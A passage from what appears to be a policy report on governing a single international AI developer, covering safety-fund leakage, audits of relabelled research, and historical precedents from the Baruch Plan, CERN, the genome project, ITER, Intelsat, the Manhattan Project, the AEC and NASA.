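where *F* is the fund's income, *ρ* is the leakage, *a* is how much each well-spent unit helps, *b* is how much each leaked unit hurts, and *c* is the gap that the fund has to close. If *a* and *b* are both 1 and *c* is 100, the fund needs an income of just over 100 without leakage, 200 with 25 per cent leakage and 500 with 40 per cent. At 50 per cent, no income is enough. If two-thirds of the levy leaked, which is the fraction of the 30 per cent floor that the managers relabel in the example, raising the rate would only make things worse.

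In a stricter version of the model, where safety knowledge accumulates gradually, a large enough fund fails if there is any leakage. Kapelko concludes that controlling leakage matters more than raising money, and would check every grant against a measure from Ren and colleagues' *Safetywashing* (2024). The measure tests whether a safety score rises with general ability across many AI models. If it does, the work probably adds little safety beyond what more capable models would have brought anyway.

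That test would catch some relabelled projects, such as training that makes an AI system better at everything. It is harder to apply to a study of a system's inner workings, which may produce no score, and Kapelko concedes that researchers have no agreed standard for such work. A correlation with general ability also differs from the fraction of money that leaks, although the model sets them equal.

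The fee is also hard to set. If a deal raises the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, the correct fee is $100 billion, which may be more than the deal is worth. Kapelko assumes that the gain from the deal will exceed any reasonable fee. If it doesn't, the companies will not make the deal, which prevents the harm but leaves the safety fund empty. In a single body, members who wanted more capability research would also set the fee, so they could reduce it by choosing a low estimate of the harm. A rate that stayed the same while the body's own risk estimates rose would reveal this.

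### Outside audit

All of these rules depend on somebody checking the labels. For the 30 per cent floor, the members would first agree on written categories with examples. The body would log each job's code, its purpose and the team that ran it. Outside auditors would then classify a random sample of jobs without seeing the original labels, and publish the difference between their labels and the originals.

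Finding suspicious jobs should be easy. If only 5 per cent of the jobs labelled as safety research were really capability research, a sample of 59 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. In the example, two-thirds of the safety computing power is relabelled, so a handful of jobs would probably be enough. Agreeing on how to classify them would take much longer. Hastings-Woodhouse compares the task with nuclear inspection, where measuring uranium enrichment helps show whether a plant is making fuel or preparing for weapons. A data centre has no comparable physical trace, so an auditor has to understand the research. Few people have both audit and AI expertise, and many of those who do would be former or future employees of the body.

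*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that audits and fines raise a company's investment in safety without public money, though they may slow the adoption of AI. But if member governments fined a body they owned, they would mostly be moving their own money around. To influence the body's managers, a penalty would have to threaten something they valued, such as their jobs or permission for the next training run.

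The managers could weaken an audit by choosing the auditors, citing security to limit what they saw, or defining the categories so loosely that any label would be correct. The members could ignore the findings. The European Court of Auditors' *EU climate action* (2020) warned that a spending target works only if the money is tracked robustly and consistently. Two years later, the auditors measured the €72 billion overstatement and found that most of the faults remained in the plans for 2021–2027, although the EU had by then raised its target to 30 per cent.

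The €72 billion finding also came after the seven-year budget had ended. A body that developed AI in two or three years would need to find out sooner if two-thirds of its safety research had never existed. Its members could require an audit of the floor before each gate and count only the units that the auditors confirmed. The managers in the example would then be credited with 100 units instead of 300, and the body would have to delay its next training run.

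## International projects that pooled resources

Governments have pooled scientists and money for large technical projects since the 1940s, and a few of these projects had rules like the earmarks and gates just described. The table covers five projects, four of which went ahead. The other, an agency to control atomic energy, most resembles a single international AI developer, but governments never set it up.

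| Project | What members would pool or did pool | Share reserved for safety or consequences | Who decided | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority (proposed 1946) | Uranium, nuclear plants, bomb research | None set | Left to a future charter | The Soviet bomb programme |
| CERN (1954) | Money and particle accelerators | None; reviews when concerns arose | CERN's management and Council | A less powerful American accelerator |
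| Human Genome Project (1990) | DNA sequencing and its results | 3–5% of the American budget | Project leaders, then Congress | A private company from 1998 |
| ITER (2006) | Reactor parts and money | None; licence conditions instead | The French nuclear regulator | None at first; private companies later |
| Intelsat (1964) | Money for satellites | None | Members, voting by investment | Few until the 1980s |

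### An international owner for the atom

In January 1946 the US State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson to plan the control of atomic energy. The committee gave the detailed work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal. Their physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their study, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), took seven weeks and proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make bomb material in quantity, and be the only organisation doing research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still do other nuclear research and run safer reactors under licence.

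The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, much like the watchdog that OpenAI asked for in 2026. They abandoned it for several reasons. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so an inspector would have to work out what its owners intended. A single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. Good scientists would not want to spend their careers policing other people's work. Above all, an agency that only inspected would fall behind the science, and its inspectors would struggle to find a factory that worked on a principle they did not know.

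The Authority's monopoly was meant to remove the need to judge intentions. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, whatever its owner plans to do with the ore. Barnard and colleagues also wanted the Authority to study explosives, so that it would be the first to learn if some other material could fuel a bomb and could then move the line between safe and dangerous activities.

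Bomb research would therefore have served as threat assessment, a form of preparedness research. The argument is sound, but the managers of a single AI body could use it to justify almost any capability project by claiming that they must build a dangerous system before anyone else does to be able to recognise one. If part of the budget were earmarked for safety, they could then count the largest training run in the world as safety spending.

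The consultants also wanted the same people to handle development and safety. Planners could then leave a uranium deposit in the ground because its output would be hard to audit, or choose an enrichment process because it was easier to control. The previous section described the opposite arrangement, a separate safety organisation. Combining the roles makes sense for early design choices, which an outside reviewer usually sees too late to change, but less sense for budgets, because one director would settle every dispute between development and safety.

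This director would also have had a lot of electricity to sell. The reactors that make bomb material also produce power, and the consultants estimated that each kilowatt from a licensed reactor would require about one kilowatt from the Authority's own reactors. If atomic power had spread, the Authority would have produced about half of it, and its customers would have wanted more plants. The consultants proposed no budget and no share for safety. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* leaves initial financing to later negotiations. For oversight, the consultants suggested that a UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, could act rather like the committees of the US Congress that approve and investigate spending.

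The Acheson–Lilienthal Report included a plan in case a member country turned on the others. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones on theirs. The report estimated that the country would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war, which would give the others time to respond. An AI body could distribute its data centres in the same way, but a country that seized a data centre and a working copy of the model could start using it the same day. MacAskill's plan therefore adds encryption and shutdown switches.

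### Why nobody built it

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept most of the design. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the UN's atomic energy commission, gives the Authority a duty to lead the world in atomic knowledge and the sole right to research explosives. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, his main change was to propose fixed penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The consultants had deliberately not mentioned punishment, to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union.

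Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only after the controls were working. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons first and setting up enforcement later. Neither side gave way in the next six months. On 31 December, 10 of the commission's 12 members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect.

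Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, notes that he had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Stalin softened his position a little in November 1946, when he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies linked to the Security Council, partly because a scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet side seemed to oppose any verification. But the proposal did not include international ownership, and the American consultants had already rejected inspection without it. Forty years later the Soviet diplomat Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. His recollection is not proof, but it is consistent with the date of the crash programme.

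The plan asked the Soviet Union to stop before it caught up with the United States, which would give up its lead in stages that had yet to be negotiated. The American consultants admitted that the US monopoly would not last, and expected the situation to change profoundly within five to 20 years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb less than three and a half years later. An American offer to merge AI development with China's would face the same difficulty if China had to stop first.

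The episode is more encouraging about what governments will consider. Zaidi and Dafoe's study of the years 1944 to 1951, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), finds that radical schemes for international control can attract broad support. According to BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, it helps if the technology is spectacularly disruptive and world politics is already in crisis. By 1946 the world had also seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas the AI incidents of 2026 caused no comparable harm.

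### CERN and the end of the world

European governments founded CERN in 1954 to build particle accelerators that none of them could afford alone. Chatham House counted 23 member states, and a couple more have joined since. Each member state sends two delegates to the governing Council, one representing its government and one representing its scientists, but has one vote. The Council decides most questions by simple majority. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, so Germany provides about a fifth of the budget, but it has the same vote as the smallest member.

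CERN's member states have equal votes, but the largest contributors still have more influence because CERN needs their money. In 1996 Germany, short of funds after reunification, pressed the CERN Council into reducing contributions just as CERN was committing to build the Large Hadron Collider. An AI body with equal votes would probably face similar pressure from whichever member paid for most of its chips.

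CERN reserves no fixed share of its budget for studying the dangers of its experiments. The LHC was the one project whose dangers many people thought CERN should worry about. Physicists had considered whether collisions could produce strangelets (hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into a strange new form) or microscopic black holes that might swallow the Earth. The LHC seemed unable to produce black holes until 2001, when the physicist Steven Giddings and others calculated that it might make one every second if space had extra dimensions.

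CERN's director-general asked six physicists to look into it. CERN's web page *The safety of the LHC* calls them independent, but *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, points out that one worked at CERN. Their 2003 report accepted that black holes might appear and concluded that they would evaporate almost at once, through a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974. Most physicists think this process occurs, but nobody has observed it. In 2004 William Unruh, whose work had helped to establish the theory, co-wrote a paper calling it an open question whether real black holes evaporate. Unruh told reporters that physics would have to be very weird for them not to, but CERN now needed a better argument for the collider's safety.

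CERN commissioned a second review in 2007, after questions from journalists and the public. This time all five reviewers came from CERN's theory division, and CERN did not describe them as independent. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) relied heavily on a new paper by Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who was one of the five reviewers. Giddings and Mangano assumed the worst case, that black holes do not evaporate. Cosmic rays have been striking stars at LHC energies for billions of years. If any resulting black holes were stable and grew quickly, they would have destroyed dense stars called white dwarfs, but astronomers can see very old white dwarfs.

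The president of CERN's Council then asked the organization's Scientific Policy Committee for an independent opinion, and the committee assigned five physicists, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft. In the *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, they fully endorsed the review and noted that the white dwarf argument would need more work before anyone applied it to much more powerful machines. CERN announced that the full committee agreed unanimously. The second opinion therefore came from one of CERN's own committees, and from within the small field that had most to gain from the machine.

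*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes a stronger criticism of the LHC's safety case than the doomsday headlines did. It objects that physicists kept changing the safety argument, adopting a new one each time advances in theory undermined the last. The paper accepts that this does not make the LHC dangerous. The final argument was the best, because it relied on observations of stars instead of an untested theory. But if the LHC had started up in 2004, its safety case would have relied on the earlier, weaker argument.

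*Probing the Improbable* (2008) praises the safety arguments as thorough and adds that they are not infallible. For very unlikely disasters, the chance of a mistake in the argument can matter more than the figure it produces:

chance of disaster = P(sound) × *p* + P(flawed) × *q*

Here *p* is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound and *q* is the chance if it is flawed. Suppose the official figure for *p* is one in a billion, *q* is one in 10,000, and the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error. The true chance of disaster is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the official figure. The best way to lower it is to have people with different training look for errors, since five colleagues from one department may well miss the same ones.

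The timing was also poor. CERN published the second review in June 2008, when it had already spent billions of francs, and sent the first beam around the ring in September. By then, nobody could have expected five of CERN's own physicists to recommend scrapping the machine unless the danger was glaring. A safety review done before construction would cost almost nothing compared with the machine, and the reviewers would find it far easier to recommend against building it.

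Nine days after the LHC's first beam, a faulty electrical connection damaged dozens of magnets. CERN spent over a year on repairs, then ran the LHC at about half its designed energy until it could strengthen the other connections. It accepted this delay even though the Tevatron, a less powerful American accelerator, was also looking for the Higgs boson. This is mildly encouraging for premise 2. However, CERN was protecting its own machine, and an international body's managers may be less patient when the danger falls on other people.

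### Paying for ethics out of the genome budget

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with the aim of sequencing all human DNA within 15 years, for about $3 billion. The United States led it, and laboratories in Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China also took part. James Watson, who headed the genome programme at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had promised at the outset that some of the money would go to research on the project's ethical, legal and social implications. The Department of Energy, the other American funder, reserved about 3 per cent of its genome budget for this research. In 1993 Congress passed a law requiring the NIH to spend at least 5 per cent of its genome budget on it.

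This earmark was a fixed share of funding, protected by law, though it covered only American spending. If it averaged 4 per cent of the $2.7 billion that the United States spent, it came to about $108 million. It paid for research on privacy, consent and genetic testing, for teaching materials, and for a task force on genetic information and insurance. Supporters of the 2008 American law against genetic discrimination by employers and health insurers drew on this research, but the law passed five years after the project had finished.

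The main criticism was that the earmark paid for research but gave nobody the job of turning it into policy. A committee of the House of Representatives made that complaint in 1992 and called for an independent body to do that job. Scholars could publish excellent work on insurance without any insurer or legislator having to respond. Critics also doubted that people who depended on the project's grants would ask whether the project should slow down.

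In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would sequence the genome in three years for about $300 million. Within days the Wellcome Trust, the British charity that funded one of the public project's largest laboratories, roughly doubled its commitment. That autumn the American agencies moved the project's finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft by 2001, a deadline they later moved up to the spring of 2000. Celera and the public project announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project completed its sequence in April 2003.

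This is the clearest case here of an outside rival changing a pooled project's pace. The project also produced a draft full of gaps first, although its original plan had emphasised finished, accurate sequence. Ethics funding did not fall, because it was a percentage of a growing budget. The NIH's genome spending rose from roughly $220 million in 1998 to $270 million in 2000, which raised the 5 per cent minimum from about $11 million to $13.5 million a year. But the race left the scholars two fewer years before the sequence was complete.

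Celera also assembled its own sequence using data from the rival public laboratories, which put their data online for free within a day. This was awkward but harmless for the genome. A non-exclusive AI body that published as freely would speed up the competitor it was trying to stay ahead of.

### ITER and a regulator that could say no

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in the south of France. In 2006, China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it. The EU pays about 45 per cent of the cost and the other six about 9 per cent each, mostly by supplying parts. Members like this because the money goes to their own manufacturers, but it means that parts made on three continents have to fit together.

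ITER's members agreed that it would obey French nuclear safety law, although international organisations are usually immune from the laws of their host country. The agreement gave the French regulator, then called ASN, the power to stop work. ASN used that power in January 2022, when it refused to let ITER start welding together the reactor's vacuum vessel. It was concerned about distortions in the vessel's sections, the load on the concrete foundation and the radiation that workers might receive.

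ITER's founders hoped to begin operating it in 2016, at a cost of around €5 billion. In 2024, its managers presented a plan to begin research in 2034 and full operation with radioactive fuel in 2039. They also added €5 billion to a cost estimate that had already reached some €20 billion. It is hard to say how much of this the regulator caused. The project was already years late before 2022, the pandemic had closed factories, and the distorted sections would have needed repair anyway, as would cooling pipes that had begun to crack. The regulator probably caused a modest part of the delay and may have prevented a longer one, since the defective sections would have been much harder to fix once welded together.

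ITER's new schedule also delays the use of radioactive fuel until after a period in which engineers can demonstrate the machine's safety under milder conditions. This resembles the staged gates proposed for AI. No rule sets aside a share of ITER's money for safety, but its managers have to spend whatever it takes to satisfy the regulator, ASN. By 2022 private fusion companies had raised several billion dollars and were promising results much sooner, but ASN had no stake in whether ITER came first and still refused.

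### What investors voted for at Intelsat

Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's plan, began in 1964 with votes based on investment. Comsat, a private company that represented the United States, started with 61 per cent of the votes and also managed the system. Important decisions needed the largest investor's votes plus another 12.5 points. The other members, who held 39 per cent, could not pass anything Comsat opposed, and to block an important decision it wanted, opponents needed more than 26.5 points, about two-thirds of the non-American votes.

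Comsat placed most of the early contracts with American manufacturers, which had the most experience but were also the companies the US government wanted to support. European members objected because they were paying for satellites that their own industries hardly helped to build. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 tied each member's investment to its use of the system, limited any member to 40 per cent of the votes on the governing board, and gradually ended Comsat's role as manager.

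Intelsat tied members' votes to their use of its satellites, which made sense for telephone calls. The heaviest users had the most say over new capacity and earned a return on the money they put in, so Intelsat built satellites that would pay for themselves. An AI body with the same rule would give most votes to the countries that ran the most AI. These countries would lose the most from a pause, and their share of the votes would grow as they came to depend on AI. A safety project with no customers would need support from members who had little reason to back it.

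Intelsat's history also bears on exclusivity. Its members had promised to consult it before setting up competing international systems, to avoid doing it significant economic harm. The Soviet bloc ran its own smaller organisation, but Intelsat faced little commercial competition for two decades. Then in 1984 President Reagan decided that separate systems were in the American national interest, and a private competitor launched its first satellite in 1988. Members turned Intelsat into a private company in 2001. The United States, the partner with the largest stake, had opened the market, so a treaty that gives one country 52 per cent of an AI body would need to address the possibility that this country would later prefer its own companies.

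### What carries over to AI

Governments managed to pool resources in the four cases where coming second would not have been a disaster. A country that didn't find the Higgs boson, sequence the first genome or run a fusion experiment could still read the results. The 1946 atomic plan concerned a weapon that might decide a war, and it failed before anyone had spent money on it. Five projects are too few to establish a rule, and the Soviet Union had other reasons to refuse. Still, AI looks much more like the atomic case, so CERN's success is poor evidence that the United States and China would merge their AI projects.

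An AI body would probably respond more strongly to a rival than the public genome project did. Venter's company threatened that project's prestige and the free availability of its data, which was enough to shorten the schedule by two years. A rival close to human-level AI would threaten the members' security and a great deal of revenue. AI developers can also speed up more easily than physicists can. Chatham House points out that AI computing hardware is modular, so it can grow much faster than earlier big science projects did.

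CERN's small spending on risk review does not show how much an AI body should spend. Its physicists could point out that cosmic rays had already caused comparable collisions many times without destroying anything. There is no such natural evidence for advanced AI systems, so an AI body's reviewers would need to run their own experiments and have the chips to do so. An AI body would, however, share CERN's difficulty in finding independent reviewers, since most people who understood LHC physics well enough to check the safety argument worked at CERN or hoped to use the collider.

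An outside regulator like ITER's would be worth copying but harder to arrange. ITER's regulator answers to French law, and France is only one of dozens of countries behind the project, so the project's managers could neither outvote the regulator nor replace it. Under MacAskill's plan, an American regulator would be inspecting half the data centres of a project that its own government controlled. ITER's managers also can't move a half-built reactor to a more permissive country, whereas a body with data centres in nine countries could move a training run in an afternoon, unless its charter required every host's regulator to approve it.

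The genome project's earmark worked partly because studies of insurance law were easy to distinguish from DNA sequencing. Alignment research is harder to distinguish from model development, but an auditor could identify preparedness research, such as planning for hospital emergencies or stockpiling vaccines, without access to the code. A body could therefore apply the 5 per cent rule to preparedness with little change, provided that some public authority also had a duty to act on the findings.

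## National programmes with a single developer

Programmes that one government ran alone also provide evidence about premise 4. The US Army had no American competitor when it built the first atomic bombs, and NASA had none when it flew the space shuttle. If domestic competition is the main thing keeping managers from spending on safety, these programmes should have spent generously on it.

### The Manhattan Project

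The Army ran the bomb project from 1942 until the end of 1946. Its leaders feared a foreign competitor rather than a domestic one. *Manhattan*, the Army's official history (Jones, 1985), describes what Americans believed to be a "desperate race with Germany".

The Manhattan District (1947), the Army organisation in charge, estimated that its accident prevention programme cost $2.8 million, or about a dollar a month per employee. The programme's government staff, which peaked at 72 people in June 1944, could only advise the officers who ran construction and production. Even so, injury rates averaged 62 per cent below those in comparable private industry, though the figures leave out Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

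Doctors worked in a separate medical section. The table combines the accident programme's cost with figures from the Manhattan District's medical history, most of which run to mid-1946.

| Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|
| Accident prevention | $2.8 million |
| Medical care at the uranium separation plants and two smaller sites | $2.3 million |
| Medical and dental services in the town of Oak Ridge, after fees | $2.8 million |
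| Medical services and public health in the town of Richland, after fees | $2.6 million |
| Research on radiation and toxic materials | Not recorded separately |

The recorded items add up to $10.5 million, or roughly half a per cent of the $1.9 billion the whole project had cost by the end of 1945. Much of this money paid for ordinary medical care. At one uranium plant, doctors treated about 150 work-related cases a day and 400 unrelated to work. The share of the project's spending that went to safety is unknown, because the universities and laboratories that did the work closest to safety research did not separate its costs from those of their other research.

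Researchers exposed groups of animals to daily doses of X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons to find out how much radiation workers could tolerate. They found that neutrons did seven or eight times as much damage as the same measured dose of gamma rays. To be safe, the doctors counted neutrons as ten times as harmful. But the plants had to run before such results were available. The data confirming the limits for X-rays and gamma rays accumulated between 1945 and June 1946, by which time the plants had made the material for the bombs.

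Secrecy also led medical researchers to duplicate work, since each group learned only what its own job required. MAGIC's separate compartments could also duplicate work, which would reduce the savings from pooling.

The project's doctors disagreed about how far to pursue goals beyond winning the war. According to the Nuclear Museum in Albuquerque, General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, set up the medical section so that its staff would answer to him. He chose Stafford Warren, a radiologist who knew the demands of industrial production, to lead it. Warren put winning the war first, while Robert Stone, who ran the health division in Chicago, wanted to learn more about radiation's long-term effects. The Manhattan District described the purpose of the medical programme as helping the project progress by protecting workers' health. Safety work that kept people well enough to work suited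 that purpose better than research that might produce useful results in ten years.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that the reaction might then spread around the world. Oppenheimer travelled halfway across the country to discuss it with Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory. Another physicist, Hans Bethe, soon calculated that such a reaction was extremely unlikely. It could spread only if the burning air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost it as radiation, and the losses appeared to be larger.

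Teller and two colleagues set out the full argument in a report dated August 1946, 13 months after the first test. They concluded that energy losses would exceed gains at any temperature, even if nitrogen reacted as readily as they thought possible. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a risk at that limit meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Bethe maintained that ignition had been impossible, so probably no one used Compton's limit as a working rule.

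The episode is mildly encouraging, because scientists who thought they were racing Hitler stopped to check whether they might destroy the world. But the check needed only a few theorists and little time, so we can't infer from it whether the project's leaders would have accepted a year's delay. The people who checked the argument were also building the bomb, and secrecy kept outsiders from looking for errors. American bomb designers made a serious error in 1954, when they misjudged how one form of lithium would behave and a test released two and a half times the predicted energy.

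### After Germany dropped out

In late 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project because of this, and he seems to have been the only scientist who did. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and Oppenheimer later testified that his laboratory never worked harder than between that surrender and the bombing of Japan.

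Japan was an enemy but not a competitor in the race for the bomb. The Manhattan District reported after the war that Japan's scientists had made even less progress than Germany's. The project's leaders had other reasons to hurry. Soldiers were dying every week, and President Truman wanted the result of the first test in time for his meeting with Stalin at Potsdam, which began the day after the test. Officials also feared what Congress would do if they had spent $2 billion on nothing. Some of them, including Groves, already saw the Soviet Union as the next rival, and only this last reason counts as race pressure.

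Unsafe work at Los Alamos continued after the war ended. Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin each received a fatal dose of radiation while handling the same plutonium core. Daghlian's accident happened a few days after Japan announced its surrender, and Slotin's in May 1946. Both were doing experiments by hand that they could have done by remote control with more time and equipment. The laboratory banned the manual method only after Slotin's accident.

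### The Atomic Energy Commission and the breeder

In January 1947 a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), took over the Army's plants and laboratories, which the 1946 plan would have given to an international owner. A 1954 law let private companies build nuclear power stations. It left the AEC responsible both for promoting nuclear power and for deciding which stations were safe enough to license.

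The AEC had no American competitor in funding reactor research, but the companies it regulated competed fiercely. General Electric and Westinghouse sold early reactors at a loss to win the market. In 1963 a New Jersey utility ordered a 515-megawatt plant, and within two years the manufacturers were designing plants of 1,000 megawatts. The industry also had to compete with coal.

Larger reactors brought a new danger. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, which can melt unless an emergency system gets water to it quickly. Manufacturers had designed such systems, but nobody had tested one under realistic conditions.

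The main test was the Loss-of-Fluid Test, or LOFT. *The Shaw Effect* (2024), a chapter of Idaho National Laboratory's history of itself, reports that the company running the AEC's testing station in Idaho began a $19.4 million programme for it in 1963. The company planned to build a 50-megawatt reactor, cut off its coolant and watch the fuel melt, and scheduled the test for the winter of 1968.

Milton Shaw became head of reactor development at the AEC in late 1964. He thought its laboratories duplicated each other's work and coordinated badly, and several commissioners and members of Congress agreed. His answer was tighter central control and, according to *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* (Rofer, 2015), a single goal for the civil programme: the fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. Shaw wanted to end duplication, as supporters of an international body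 do, but he wanted to spend the money on the breeder.

LOFT was about a tenth complete when Shaw stopped it to impose stricter quality standards. Idaho National Laboratory records that officials then held back or cut money that Congress had already approved. They laid people off, and construction halted entirely from May 1968 to October 1970. Suppliers refused to bid for one pump because the specifications were so demanding. The AEC's regulators wanted the results to judge licence applications, but they had no research budget of their own to pay for the work.

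Meanwhile, the breeder programme received $682 million of federal money between 1969 and 1972, according to official figures cited in *Introduction*, the opening of Cochran's critique of the programme. Its share of federal spending on energy research and development rose from 37 to 45 per cent. LOFT's original budget would have paid for about six weeks of work on the breeder.

LOFT's loss of priority is much better documented than any transfer of its money to the breeder. Cochran cites one estimate that the AEC had diverted many of its safety and general technology programmes to problems specific to the breeder. Some Idaho scientists suspected Shaw of taking LOFT's funds for the breeder, but the laboratory's history reports this as their belief and traces no transfers.

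Shaw believed that well-built emergency systems would prevent a meltdown, so he considered studying one a waste of money. Some AEC staff also doubted that a small reactor would reveal much about a large one. These were reasonable technical objections to the original test. But Shaw was responsible for getting nuclear power built, and his judgement that the expensive safety experiment could wait suited that responsibility.

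### The hearings and the end of the AEC

Semiscale, a cheaper experiment in Idaho, made the argument public. It was a model reactor that used electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel. In tests between November 1970 and March 1971, steam pressure unexpectedly kept any emergency water from reaching the core. The AEC responded with stricter interim rules for emergency cooling.

Critics still thought these rules were too weak, and the AEC held public hearings that began in January 1972 and produced more than 22,000 pages of testimony. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used internal documents and cross-examination to show that many of the AEC's own experts doubted the rules. Two of its regulatory staff had advised against adopting them. A specialist from Oak Ridge named more than two dozen colleagues who shared his doubts about whether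 the computer models could predict what would happen in a real accident.

People inside the organisation had the knowledge but could not get the money or decisions they needed to act on it. Some were afraid to speak. According to Idaho National Laboratory, Idaho scientists secretly met a reporter from *Science* at night on a back street in 1972. The AEC controlled most jobs in their field, as an exclusive AI body would in its own.

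In 1973 Dixy Lee Ray, the AEC's new chair, moved safety research out of Shaw's division and into a separate one, and Shaw resigned. That December the AEC lowered the temperature limit for fuel cladding in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. From January 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed reactors and had its own research office, while a separate agency developed energy technology, including the breeder. Congress made the change partly because the hearings had damaged the AEC's reputation, and partly because, after the oil embargo of 1973, the government wanted one agency to develop every source of energy.

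LOFT ran its first nuclear test in December 1978, ten years late. Three months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its coolant and partly melted.

### NASA during and after the Moon race

NASA's history goes against the expectation that safety improves when a race ends. In January 1967, three astronauts died in a fire during a test of the first Apollo spacecraft. NASA was racing the Soviet Union to the Moon and had to land there by the end of the decade, but it flew no astronauts for the next 20 months while engineers redesigned the capsule.

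The Moon race ended in 1969. The official inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger found that Apollo's "extensive and redundant safety program" had become ineffective by 1986 (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 1986). NASA's budget peaked at over 4 per cent of federal spending in 1966 and was under 1 per cent in 1986. Ending the race freed resources, but the government spent them outside the space programme.

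Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after cold weather stiffened a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets. In a teleconference the night before, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching, but their managers overruled them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) noticed after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had invited them to the teleconference, and none sat on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown.

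According to the commission, the chief engineer at NASA's headquarters was responsible for safety across the agency but had a staff of only 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth of his. At some NASA centres, safety staff also worked for the managers whose projects they were supposed to check.

NASA was in a hurry because it had promised frequent, cheap flights. It had persuaded the government to launch almost all American satellites on the shuttle, and planned to fly 24 missions a year by 1990, up from nine in 1985. Europe's Ariane rocket competed for commercial satellites, so race pressure played some part. But most of the pressure came from waiting customers and the need to justify the shuttle's cost to Congress.

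The commission recommended a safety office with its own staff and direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created one, whose head reported directly to the administrator, and flew no shuttles for 32 months. The change did not last. In the 1990s, the shuttle programme lost 40 per cent of both its budget and its workforce to pay for other projects, according to the historian John Logsdon in PBS's *Columbia Report*. By then, the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia was NASA's partner in building a space station.

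On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, and seven more astronauts died. Foam insulation had struck its wing during launch. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the damage, but managers refused. Logsdon sat on the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which found that budget cuts had again left the safety system short of resources, staff, independence and authority. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the board concluded that this was not true in practice. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal to let any member of an AI project's staff halt a training run could fail in the same way if managers made clear that they did not want objections.

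By 2003, the space station had gone billions of dollars over budget, and NASA had promised the White House and Congress that it would launch a particular section by 19 February 2004. This created schedule pressure that had nothing to do with a rival. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date.

The board traced both accidents partly to budget and policy decisions by leaders at the White House, Congress, and NASA. In an international body, member governments would fill the role of these leaders. The board also objected that safety offices depended on funding from the shuttle programme they were meant to oversee. It recommended a technical authority that headquarters would fund directly and that would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

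### Naval Reactors

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, Naval Reactors, is the best counterexample. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led it from 1949 to 1982, controlled the design of every American naval reactor and the training of the officers who ran them. The Navy has never reported a reactor accident on one of its ships. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2003), an outside government body, praised the programme's continuing commitment to protecting the public, but it was responding to reports that Naval Reactors had written about itself.

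Rickover's programme had a formidable rival in the Soviet Union, which launched its first nuclear submarine three years after the American one and eventually built a larger fleet. The Soviet programme also had a poor safety record. In 1961 the reactor on the submarine K-19 lost its coolant at sea, and the crew had to improvise a cooling system because the builders had not installed a backup. Eight men died of radiation within weeks. Both countries had a single developer and were racing each other, so those conditions can't explain why the Americans took so much more care.

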